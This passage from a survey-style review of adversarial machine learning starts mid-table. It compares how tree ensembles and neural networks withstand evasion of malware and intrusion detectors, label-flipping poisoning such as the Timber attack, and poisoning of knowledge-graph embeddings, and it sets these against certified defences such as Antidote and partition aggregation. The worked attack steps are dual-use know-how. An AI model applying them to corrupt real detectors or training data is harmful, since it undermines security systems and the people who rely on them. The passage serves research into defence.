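| LSE-Forest (restricted trees) | 24.2 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.2 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 0% | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4 |
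| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6 | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3 |
| MalSets without the weight constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.4 |

No attack evaded the monotone detectors. The monotone constraint lowered the boosted trees' F1 score by 37%, although using 100,000 features instead of 10,000 recovered some of the loss. MalSets scored 20% lower than its unconstrained version but still matched the ordinary random forest. All the F1 scores were low, partly because only about a tenth of the apps were malware and new apps kept differing from the training data.

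In the third setting, the other detectors could learn from attacked samples, and DRMD benefited far more than the trees did. In the figures above, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified an app as harmless. In a second version, the attacker continued until the detector was so confident in that classification that it was unlikely to refer the app to the analyst. This reduced LightGBM's F1 score further, from 9.1 to 5.4, but did not reduce DRMD's further. The monotone detectors did equally well in every version because no available fragment could lower their scores.

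LSE-Forest's designers built it to resist changes within a distance limit, which did not help against attackers who graft many features onto an app.

The monotone guarantee holds only if everything the detector saw before the attack is still there afterward. Malware authors can break this condition by encrypting a suspicious string or replacing a function call with an equivalent one. Herzog and colleagues accept that such attacks are feasible and leave them as an open problem. A monotone spam filter likewise would not stop a spammer who spells out a web address, because that removes the link. The guarantee also doesn't cover malware that the detector already misses, or attackers who corrupt the training data.

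### Trees and networks under the same constraints

The malware benchmark also compares trees with neural networks fairly evenly, since the attacker worked under the same rules against each. Neither kind of model was safe without special protection. Even a blind attacker, who saw only the detector's verdict, could evade both kinds by adding random fragments to an app until it passed as harmless. This attack got 79% of detected malware past the random forest, 68% past LightGBM, and between 12% and 98% past the neural networks. The lowest rate was for RAMDA, a network designed to resist added content, but the strongest attacker still evaded it 64% of the time.

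*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) tested detectors on a live Raspberry Pi. A port scan probes a machine to find which services it offers, and the attacker trained a program by trial and error to scan without being noticed. In attacks on the model itself, the program evaded a boosted-tree model 92.9% of the time in a black-box setting and a neural network 98.1% of the time in a white-box setting. More knowledge did not help against the trees, where the gray-box rate was 61.9% and varied widely between runs.

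Most other studies alter recorded features instead of sending real traffic, so they need rules to exclude impossible records. For example, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) requires whole numbers of packets and doesn't let the attacker change the protocol. However, it warns that such rules don't guarantee realistic traffic.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show how much the rules and the choice of adversarial attack can affect the result for a single tree model. They trained CatBoost, another kind of boosted-tree model, to recognise network attacks from four features, with 99.7% accuracy. They then tried to make it classify 737 records of network attacks as harmless, computing every adversarial attack by querying the model itself.

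| Attack | Records classified as harmless | Are the altered records valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM, designed for tabular data | 84.5% | yes |
| HopSkipJump, with constraints | 48.3% | yes |
| Boundary Attack, with constraints | 12.2% | yes |
| HopSkipJump, without constraints | 100% | no |
| ZOO | 0% | no records changed |

ZOO estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input, so it fails when those changes don't affect the model's output. Testing with ZOO alone would make the trees look perfectly robust. The unconstrained version of HopSkipJump, by contrast, fooled the model every time, but partly by putting values as high as 247,739 into features that can only be 0 or 1. After Silva and colleagues discounted unrealistic records, its success rate fell to 0.14%.

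These results seem to conflict with Zaro's, where exact attacks on trees almost always failed, but the difference may have more to do with what the attacker could change than with the models. Zaro's attacker could change only about half the features. The CatBoost model had only four features, and A2PM could change the protocol and the connection state, which are probably hard to alter without changing the network attack itself.

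Comparisons based on transferred attacks are harder to interpret, since an attack computed on one model may miss the weaknesses of another. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, computed eight kinds of attack on a neural network and tried them on 14 other intrusion detectors. The attacks could change any feature, without regard to network protocols. Alatawi reports detection rates for ordinary and altered attacks combined, from which the approximate rates for altered attacks follow:

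| Detector | Ordinary attacks detected | Altered attacks detected | How the attack reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neural network | 92% | 18% | computed against it |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% | transferred |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 48% | transferred |
| Second neural network | 91% | 68% | transferred |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 75% | transferred |

The first network did worst, but it was the only model the attacker had targeted, and the others faced only attacks transferred from it. Among those others, the second network withstood the attacks better than the random forest and XGBoost, and nearly as well as LightGBM, so the results don't show that trees are generally more robust than networks.

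Other studies find that the ranking changes with the attack. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) tested detectors for the internal networks of cars. Gradient attacks were highly effective against neural networks, while forged messages that followed the car network's protocol affected trees more. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Djilani and colleagues, transferred attacks fooled random forests and XGBoost more often than TabTransformer, a neural network for tabular data.

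## Random forests trained on corrupted data

TREANT and the monotone detectors protect a finished model from altered inputs, but they do not protect a learner from wrong training labels. In the ten-email example, relabelling only email 5 as spam removed a split from the tree. As with evasion, an attack can show that damage is possible, but only a proof that covers every permitted change to the data can rule it out.

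With ten emails, the defender could get that proof by brute force. If an attacker can relabel up to two emails, there are only 56 possible data sets, so the defender can train a tree on each one and compare the predictions. With 1,000 examples and up to ten wrong labels, there are more than 10^23 possible data sets, so both attackers and defenders need shortcuts.

### Information gain and a single wrong label

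Many poisoning attacks use gradients, which trees lack. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) therefore introduced Timber, a white-box attack that exploits the way tree learners choose splits. It flips a limited number of training labels.

The learner scores each possible split by its information gain, which depends on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is. If a share p of the examples is positive, the entropy is

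H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 if all the labels agree and 1 if they are evenly divided. Information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two sides after it, weighted by the number of examples on each side.

Suppose a split divides 11 points, sending four positive and one negative to the left, and two positive and four negative to the right. The entropy is 0.99 for all 11 points, 0.72 for the left side and 0.92 for the right. The weighted average of the two sides is 0.83, so the gain is 0.16. A single flipped label can change it a lot:

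| Label flipped | Left side afterwards | Right side afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 positive, 1 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.16 |
| A positive point on the left | 3 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.05 |
| A negative point on the left | 5 positive, 0 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.44 |
| A positive point on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 5 negative | 0.31 |
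| A negative point on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | 0.07 |

Whether a flipped label changes the tree depends on how it affects the gains of both the chosen split and its rivals. Suppose a rival sends four positive and two negative points to the left, and two positive and three negative to the right. Its gain is 0.05, so the learner chooses the first split. The attacker then relabels a positive point that lies on the left of the first split but on the right of the rival. The first split's gain falls to 0.05 and the rival's rises to 0.16, so the learner switches to the rival and may build different subtrees below it. If the relabelled point had been on the left of both splits, the rival's gain would have fallen to 0.01 and the learner would have kept the first split.

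Calzavara and colleagues call a training point stable at a node if flipping its label would not change the node's best split. Checking this requires only the number of positive and negative points on each side of each split, which the learner already counts.

### Retraining only part of the tree

A simple greedy attack flips one label, retrains the model, measures the accuracy and restores the label. After trying every label, it permanently flips the one that reduced accuracy the most, then starts again. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, the attacker may have to train 2.5 million trees.

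Timber finds the same flips with less computation. It follows the chosen point down the tree from the root. At each node where the point is stable, the split stays the same, and only the branch containing the point can change. At the first node where the point is not stable, Timber retrains only the sub-tree below. If that node holds 400 of the 1,000 training points, for example, Timber retrains on only those 400.

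A faster version of Timber starts with the points that require the least retraining and accepts the first flip that reduces accuracy at all. In a forest, Timber retrains the affected part of each tree and measures the accuracy of the whole forest.

Calzavara and colleagues measured how long each attack took to flip 10% of the training labels, using 16 parallel threads:

| Data set | Examples | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
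|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | over 10 hours | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 6,497 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 569 | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

Timber saved little time on Wine because many splits were unstable. For more than 70% of the training points, the sub-tree that needed retraining held at least half the data on average. On Musk2 and Spambase, this was true of fewer than 40% of the points. The dataset therefore strongly affects how easily one label can change the upper part of a tree.

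### Flipping a tenth of the labels

The experiments used random forests of 7 to 15 trees, and the attacker only changed labels from positive to negative. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the attacker flipped 10% of all training labels. It also includes results for two defences.

| Data set | No attack | Timber | Timber, neighbour check | Timber, bagging | Early stopping | Early stopping, neighbour check | Early stopping, bagging |
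|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The largest drop was on Musk2, a collection of molecules that the forest has to classify as musks or non-musks. The version with early stopping reduced the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.34. The best attack that knew nothing about the learner reduced it to 0.49, so knowledge of the learner helped, but an attacker could do a lot of damage without it. Attacks that don't use this knowledge finish within seconds. Random flips did so little at these budgets that Calzavara and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

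The full version of Timber reduced the Musk2 score only to 0.39, although it examines more flips in each round. Both versions choose one flip at a time, and the best next flip is not always part of the best set of flips. A better search might lower the score further than either did.

An attacker who can relabel 10% of the training examples can mislabel a large share of a small class. Only about 15% of the molecules in Musk2 are musks, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on musks mislabels about two thirds of them. The same budget is enough to relabel about 40% of the positive examples in Wine and a quarter of those in Spambase. An attacker who can relabel most of a class can probably damage any learner.

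Accuracy on Musk2 fell from 96% to 88%, but a model that never predicts "musk" would be about 85% accurate. The F1 score and accuracy together imply that the poisoned forest correctly classified only about a fifth of the musks. An operator who monitored accuracy alone could easily underestimate the attack.

### Correcting labels and training on small samples

The neighbour check is a form of sanitisation, or cleaning the training data before learning. It compares each example with its 4, 8 or 12 nearest neighbours and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the example that label. This works well for isolated errors. But if an attacker has relabelled most of the musks in a region, the check may give the wrong label to a musk that was correctly labelled.

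Bagging trains many models on different samples of the data and takes a majority vote. This test trained 5 to 40 forests, each on 2.5% to 20% of the examples. If only one example is corrupt and each sample contains 2.5% of the data, 97.5% of the models train without it. But if a tenth of the labels are flipped, every model trains on corrupt examples. A 2.5% sample of the Musk2 training data contains about 130 examples, about 13 of them with flipped labels.

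Both defences helped on every data set, but on average they left the F1 score 0.16 to 0.17 below its original value. Breast-Cancer was the only data set where both defences brought the forest close to its original performance. The classes there are easy to separate, and even a tree with a single split scores 0.95.

These results may overstate how well the defences work. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best F1 score on validation data, but a real defender may not be able to do this if the validation labels are also suspect. The attacks also targeted the undefended forest, and an attacker who expected a neighbour check could concentrate the flips where the new labels would match those of neighbouring points.

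However, the attacker had perfect knowledge of the data and settings, and the forests were small. They were also trained without the usual random sampling of examples, so every tree's training data included all the flipped labels. In an ordinary forest, each tree's sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. It is unclear how much this sampling would reduce the damage, or whether forests with hundreds of trees would be less affected.

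Timber also doesn't extend easily to boosted trees. Each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones, so one changed label can alter every later tree, and retraining a single sub-tree is not enough. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested a cruder attack on a boosted-tree malware detector, in which files designed for evasion made up 10% of the training data. The damage varied greatly with the program that generated the files.

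### Following every training set at once

In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) consider a defender who suspects that an attacker contributed up to n training examples but doesn't know which ones. The honest data set is then the full set minus some group of up to n examples. If the learner makes the same prediction for an input whichever such group is removed from the training data, the attacker cannot have affected that prediction.

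Their example has 13 points on a line, at the integers 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4 and 11 to 14 are black, and the other seven are white. A tree with one split does best with the threshold "at most 10", which leaves seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right. An input of 5 goes left, where 7/9 of the points are white, so the tree predicts white.

If up to two of the points may be malicious, there are 92 possible honest data sets: the full set, 13 sets with one point missing and 78 with two missing. Training 92 small trees is easy, but the number of possibilities grows too fast for this to work on real data. Drews and colleagues therefore wrote a program, Antidote, that never lists them. It represents all 92 sets by a single pair, the 13 points and the number 2, and runs the learner on that pair:

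1. For each possible split, it calculates the best and worst scores that any of the 92 sets could produce.
2. It keeps every split that might be the best for at least one set. In this example, "at most 10" remains a best split whichever two points are missing.
3. It keeps only the points on the same side of the split as the input. Here, that leaves nine points, up to two of which may be malicious.
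4. It calculates the lowest and highest possible share of each colour among those points.

If the two missing points are both white, the white share is 5/7, or 71%. If they are the two black points on the left, it is 100%. White has a majority throughout this range, so the prediction for 5 is certain to be white.

This technique is called abstract interpretation. Program analysts use it to run a program on a description of many possible inputs instead of on one input at a time. Here the program is the tree learner and its inputs are training sets. The technique suits trees well because the learner chooses splits by counting labels, and it is easy to calculate how much a count can change when up to n examples are missing. Antidote also follows only the path taken by the input being classified, so it never needs to represent a whole tree.

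The calculation can be too cautious. Suppose either of two splits might be the best, and the input reaches five points under one and five under the other, with one point in common. In either case, up to one of the five points may be malicious. If the program merges the two groups, it gets nine points and has to allow for up to five missing ones, because four of the nine don't belong to the first group and one more may be malicious. A more precise version of Antidote keeps the two cases separate, but takes more time and memory. Neither version ever certifies a vulnerable prediction as robust, but both may fail to certify a robust one.

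### What Antidote proved, and at what cost

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on trees up to four levels deep. They used data sets of iris flowers, breast-tumour records (two sets) and the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 120 to 13,007 training examples. The digits came in two versions, greyscale and black and white.

On greyscale digits, where trees of depth 2 were 97.6% accurate, Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images against 64 malicious examples, about 0.5% of the training set. These proofs took about 800 seconds each on average, and each covered more than 10^174 possible training sets. For one digit, Antidote proved robustness to 192 malicious examples, about 1.5% of the data, in 90 seconds.

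With the simpler black-and-white images and trees of depth 3, the precise version certified 52 of 100 images against 64 malicious examples, using an average of 32 seconds and 1,650 megabytes of memory per image. The version that merges cases used 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes but certified only 15 images.

Running time increases quickly with depth. For the same images and budget, the precise version took 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. Greyscale images were harder because each pixel has many possible thresholds. At depth 3, every greyscale test reached the one-hour limit, even with a budget of 0.05%.

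Deeper trees can also be more stable. On the iris data, Antidote could prove little for trees with a single split, because one leaf contained equal numbers of two species and a single example could change the prediction. A second split separated the two species and made the predictions more stable.

These certificates cover any examples an attacker adds, including correctly labelled ones like the worm samples that misled Polygraph. They don't cover Timber's attack, because removing examples from the poisoned data doesn't restore the labels that Timber flipped. Another difference is that the certificates apply to single trees, whereas Timber's results are for forests.

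### Certificates against wrong labels

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended Antidote to flipped labels, missing examples and combinations of different errors. A defender can also assume that the errors affect only one group, for example that the only wrong labels are some of the rejections of Black job applicants.

A flipped label is more harmful than an added example. Among the 13 points, if two are malicious additions, the true white share on the left could be as low as 5/7. If two white labels there are wrong instead, the true share is only 5/9, because each correction turns a white point black.

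Meyer and colleagues tested shallow trees on three data sets about people. The Drug Consumption tree had one split and was 76% accurate. The COMPAS tree, which predicts criminal reoffending, also had one split and was 64% accurate. The Adult Income tree had two levels and was 83% accurate. The table shows the share of test predictions that the program certified when up to the given percentage of training labels could be wrong.

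| Data set | Training examples | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 81.9% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 95.8% | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | out of memory | out of memory |

Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between data sets to how cleanly the best split separates the labels. The best split separates them least cleanly on COMPAS, so fewer wrong labels are enough to change the outcome there.

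The same thing happened within COMPAS. With 0.4% of the labels in doubt, the program certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and 38.8% of White men, but for no Black people. Imprecision in the program could have caused part of this gap, so Meyer and colleagues also changed labels at random and retrained the tree. This changed more predictions for Black people than for White people. Many other predictions remained undecided, because the program could not certify them and the random search did not change them.

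Timber's experiments begin with a budget of 1% of the labels, and at that level even the simplest trees can rarely be certified as robust. Nobody knows how much of the range between the certifiable budgets and 1% is dangerous, and how much is safe but can't be proved so with current methods.

### Guarantees from noise

A designer can build a learner that is easier to certify instead of analysing an ordinary one. Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* that Antidote's guarantees are weak for deeper trees, since four malicious examples are often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero at depth 4. Their learner, PrivaTree, adds randomness when it chooses splits and labels leaves.

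The randomness provides differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. Adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. After x such changes, the factor is at most e^(xε). The expected accuracy on poisoned data is therefore at least

e^(−xε) × the expected accuracy on clean data.

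On MagicTelescope, a data set of telescope signals, an ordinary tree was 78.1% accurate. PrivaTree was 65.4% accurate with ε = 0.1, but its guaranteed accuracy fell to 24.1% if 0.1% of the examples, about ten, were malicious. With ε = 0.01, it was 58.5% accurate on clean data, and its guaranteed accuracy was 52.9% with the same number of malicious examples. That guarantee fell to 20.1% if 1% of the examples were malicious.

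Always guessing the same class would be about 50% accurate on this data set, so only one of these guarantees beats guessing, and only slightly. The guarantee depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data, so on the much larger Higgs data set, just 0.1% reduced it to zero. Actual attacks may do far less damage than the formula allows, but it guarantees too little accuracy to be of much practical use here.

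### Guarantees from voting

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, a stricter form of bagging, gives better certificates. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A corrupt example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 51 trees vote 36 to 15 for a label, ten corrupt examples can narrow the vote to 26 to 25 but can't change the result.

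More trees allow a larger budget, but each tree learns from less data. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 trees, each tree is trained on five examples. Vos and colleagues also point out that such an ensemble loses the readability of a single tree.

The calculation assumes that one corrupt label is always enough to change a tree's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a separate certificate for each model. If each of the 36 models in the majority needs at least three flipped labels to change its vote, an attacker must flip at least 33 labels to change the required 11 votes, so the ensemble's prediction is safe against 32 flips instead of ten.

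When the models need different numbers of flips, the attacker would choose the combination that takes the fewest flips in total. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed how to find it quickly by treating the choice as a kind of knapsack problem. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ten parts with the new certificates tolerated up to 26.5% more flips in the median case than 1,000 parts without them. The experiments used neural networks and linear classifiers, but the method should also work for trees if each tree has its own certificate.

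*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses randomized smoothing to protect linear classifiers against flipped training labels. Earlier work used the technique against evasion, by classifying many randomly altered copies of an input and taking the most common prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead randomize the training labels, so that a few flipped ones have limited influence on the result. They calculate the robustness guarantee with a formula rather than estimating it from random samples.

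### Predictions with a reliability range

Unlike these certificates, a robustly reliable learner guarantees that a particular prediction is correct, provided that the true rule belongs to a known class and no more than a stated number of training examples are corrupt. If two rules in the class fit the data but disagree about an input, the learner must abstain. With flexible models such as deep trees, it would usually have to abstain on new inputs, because for any possible answer there is usually a tree that gives it and still fits the training data.

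Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, present a learner that takes the complexity of rules into account. It first looks for the simplest rule that makes at most b mistakes on the training data, where b is the number of examples that might be corrupt. It then looks for the simplest rule within the same limit that gives the opposite answer for the new input. It outputs the first rule's answer and the complexity of both rules. This answer is guaranteed to be correct if at most b examples are corrupt and the true rule is simpler than the second rule.

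They illustrate this with positive and negative points on a line, measuring complexity by how often the label changes from left to right. Fitting all the points requires seven changes. A new point lies among positive examples, and the learner's output for it depends on b:

| Corrupt examples allowed | Answer | Changes needed for this answer | Changes needed for the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
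| 0 | positive | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | positive | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | positive | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | positive | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | either | 1 | 1 |
| 7 or 8 | negative | 0 | 1 |

With no corrupt examples, labeling the new point negative would require a small negative region inside a positive one, which adds two changes. If the learner allows one mistake, it can ignore an isolated negative example, which simplifies both rules. With seven mistakes allowed, the simplest rule labels every point negative, so the answer becomes "negative". A user who thinks that the true rule has at most three changes and that at most three examples are corrupt can rely on the answer "positive". If the user suspects six corrupt examples, neither answer is reliable.

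An attacker can't shrink the set of inputs that receive this guarantee by adding examples, because the learner already allows for every sufficiently simple rule with up to b mistakes, and additional examples can only rule some of them out. Blum and Saless also prove how much clean data is enough to make most answers reliable when the inputs lie on a line. If the true rule's answer changes c times along the line, the number of examples needed for the guarantee to cover all but a share ε of inputs grows roughly in proportion to (b + 1)c/ε, as long as the inputs are not too sparse near those changes.

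For data with many features, the learner can measure complexity by how close an input lies to the rule's boundary. For each possible label, it takes the training examples with other labels, ignores the b closest to the input in case they are corrupt, and measures the distance to the next closest. It then picks the label with the largest distance. This is fast, but some other complexity measures make the problem computationally hard. For example, finding the rule with the widest margin around all the examples is NP-hard when there are three or more classes.

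Blum and Saless did not test their learner on decision trees. The learner's guarantee also depends on an assumption about how complex the true rule is, and the training data alone can't confirm that assumption.

### Comparing forests with neural networks

Neural networks are harder to analyse in this way because training repeatedly adjusts all the weights, and each example can affect every step. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the first exact certificates for networks whose training labels may have been flipped. An infinitely wide network behaves like a support vector machine, so they could write its training as a set of constraints and solve these together with the attacker's choice of labels. For wide networks of finite width, the results hold with high probability.

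The main tests were on graph networks, which classify the members of a network partly by their connections. On a small graph of friendships in a karate club, a single wrong label reduced one model's accuracy by 50%. Removing the nonlinear step from that model made it much more robust. The ranking of designs changed with the data. For most designs, there was a middle range in the number of flipped labels where additional flips did little further damage.

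In a graph as small as the karate club, one label is a substantial share of the training data, and its influence spreads along the connections. Flipping it is not comparable to flipping one of the thousands of labels in Musk2, so the karate-club result doesn't show that networks are easier to poison than forests.

The original method only worked for a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for standard image datasets, again for infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, the available bounds on training are often too loose to be useful after a few steps.

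We can't tell whether trees or networks are more robust by comparing their certificates, because the certificates differ in tightness. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that an exact certificate gives a model's true worst case, while an incomplete one may underestimate its robustness by an unknown amount. Antidote's certificates are incomplete, so a tree with a lower certified budget than a network could still be more robust.

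There doesn't seem to be a fair comparison of attacks either. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares poisoned random forests with logistic regression and linear support vector machines, but leaves neural networks to future work. Calzavara and colleagues attacked only forests.

A modest comparison between a forest and a small neural network should be feasible. The simple greedy attack works on any model, because it only flips a label, retrains and measures the accuracy. On a data set the size of Breast-Cancer, with 455 training examples and 45 flips, it would train each model about 20,000 times at most, which is practical for both. Both models would face the same budget and search, although the search might come closer to the worst case for one than for the other.

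## Knowledge graphs: false facts and the rules learned from them

Many organisations store what they know in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two things by a named relation, such as "Tokyo, located in, Japan". Programs learn from these graphs to predict missing facts. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) gives the example of a financial regulator looking for hidden links between account holders, some of whom have good reason to falsify their details. Companies often build the graphs automatically from web pages or user submissions, which makes it easy to insert false facts. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) adds that false facts can get in even if the curator uses only trustworthy sources, and that an attacker doesn't need many.

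### How a learner turns facts into rules

AnyBURL, a symbolic learner for knowledge graphs, samples paths through the graph and replaces the names with variables. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) gives an example with two linked facts, that Alice lives in the Netherlands and that the language of the Netherlands is Dutch. AnyBURL can learn from such paths that people speak the language of the country they live in.

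A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023), for example, AnyBURL learned the rule that a drug linked to tachycardia is also linked to hypotension. The training data linked 238 drugs to tachycardia and 150 of those to hypotension as well, so the confidence was 63%. A prediction counts as correct only if the graph already contains it, so a true prediction that is missing from the graph lowers the confidence as much as a false one.

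Cropper and Dumančić explain that inductive logic programming systems usually search in one of two directions. A top-down system starts with a very general rule and adds conditions to exclude negative examples. A bottom-up system starts with particular examples and keeps what they share. If one image contains a circle and a downward-pointing triangle, and another contains only a downward-pointing triangle, the system learns that target images contain a downward-pointing triangle. Polygraph's conjunction learner also kept everything its samples shared, so irrelevant facts common to all the examples should mislead a bottom-up system in the same way.

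### Removing a rule and creating one

Suppose a learner keeps rules with a confidence of at least 0.5, and one of them says that people live in the country where their employer has its offices. The rule's conditions match 20 people in the graph, and 16 of them live in that country, so the confidence is 16/20 = 0.8. An attacker adds 20 employees who live elsewhere, or whose home the graph doesn't record. The confidence falls to 16/40 = 0.4, and the learner drops the rule. The added facts could all be true, for example if the company employs people abroad.

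The attacker didn't need all 20. If a rule is right in r of n cases, k wrong cases push its confidence below a threshold t when

k > r/t − n.

Here 13 new employees are enough. The rule about tachycardia would take 63, because it is based on more cases. An attacker who can delete facts could instead remove seven of the 16 correct homes, which lowers the confidence to 9/20 = 0.45.

False facts can also make the learner accept a new rule. Suppose ten people in the graph studied in a country, and the graph records that three of them were born there. The rule "people are born where they study" has a confidence of 0.3, so the learner ignores it. The attacker then falsely records the country as the birthplace of two others in the group whose birthplaces are missing. This raises the confidence to 0.5, and the learner starts to predict birthplaces for everyone else who studied abroad. Zhao, Lin and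 colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, illustrate the same danger with a false fact that the director James Cameron was born in the USA.

A rule's confidence affects predictions even without a threshold. AnyBURL normally scores each possible answer by the most confident rule that produces it, so weakening one rule can move a wrong answer to the top. An attacker can also leave the rules unchanged and add facts that satisfy the conditions of a trusted rule. For example, a single false fact about Bob's employer can produce a false prediction about where he lives.

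### Poisoning a neural model through logical patterns

Most programs that complete knowledge graphs learn embeddings rather than readable rules. Embeddings represent every entity and relation as a list of numbers, and the program scores a possible fact by combining the lists for its subject, relation and object. TransE adds the subject's list to the relation's list and checks how close the sum is to the object's list. DistMult multiplies the three lists position by position and adds up the products. To complete a fact, the program scores every entity as a possible answer and ranks them.

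Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, attacked four embedding models through three logical patterns:

- Symmetry: if x has a relation to y, then y has the same relation to x.
- Inversion: if Karl owns an account, then Karl is the account's owner.
- Composition: two linked facts imply a third, as in the rule about languages.

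The attacker wants the model to rank a true but missing fact lower, such as Karl's affiliation with a mobster. To do this, the attacker chooses a decoy, such as Karl's affiliation with the innocent Bob, and tries to make the model rank it higher. The attacker adds only facts that imply the decoy through one of the patterns, not the decoy itself. If the pattern is symmetry, the attacker adds the fact that Bob is affiliated with Karl.

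Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways to choose the decoy. The first takes the answer that the model ranks just below the correct one, since a small change in scores might reverse their order. The second takes the entity whose list of numbers is least similar to that of the correct answer. The third takes the decoy that most violates the pattern. If the model gives the facts that imply the decoy a plausibility of b, and the decoy itself a plausibility of h, the attacker minimises 1 − b(1 − h). With b = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the score is 0.19. This low score indicates a good decoy because the model rates the premises as plausible but does not yet rate the conclusion as plausible.

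The experiments used two standard data sets. WN18RR contains 86,835 training facts about relations between English words, and FB15k-237 contains 272,115 about people, films, places and other things. The targets were test facts that the model originally ranked in the top ten. A symmetry attack added at most two false facts per target, or about 3% of the training data on WN18RR. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the WN18RR targets, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Each column gives the most damaging version of the attack.

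| Model | No attack | Random false facts | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Exploiting symmetry did by far the most damage. For ComplEx, the share of correct answers ranked first fell from 84% to 24%. DistMult is easy to attack this way because multiplication ignores order. It gives "Bob is affiliated with Karl" and "Karl is affiliated with Bob" the same score, so training it on one statement also trains it on the other.

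The other patterns did little more damage than random facts, and composition improved TransE. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that adding a composition pattern helped TransE with all facts, including the targets, because WN18RR originally had none. Inversion may have failed because the makers of both data sets had removed inverse relations. On an older version of WN18RR that still had them, inversion was the best attack on ComplEx.

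On FB15k-237, the symmetry attacks lowered scores from 0.61–0.63 to 0.46–0.53. Random facts reduced ComplEx's score from 0.61 to 0.54, and the most effective choice of facts reduced it only to 0.51. Entities in this dataset have many more connections, so a few false facts per target have less effect.

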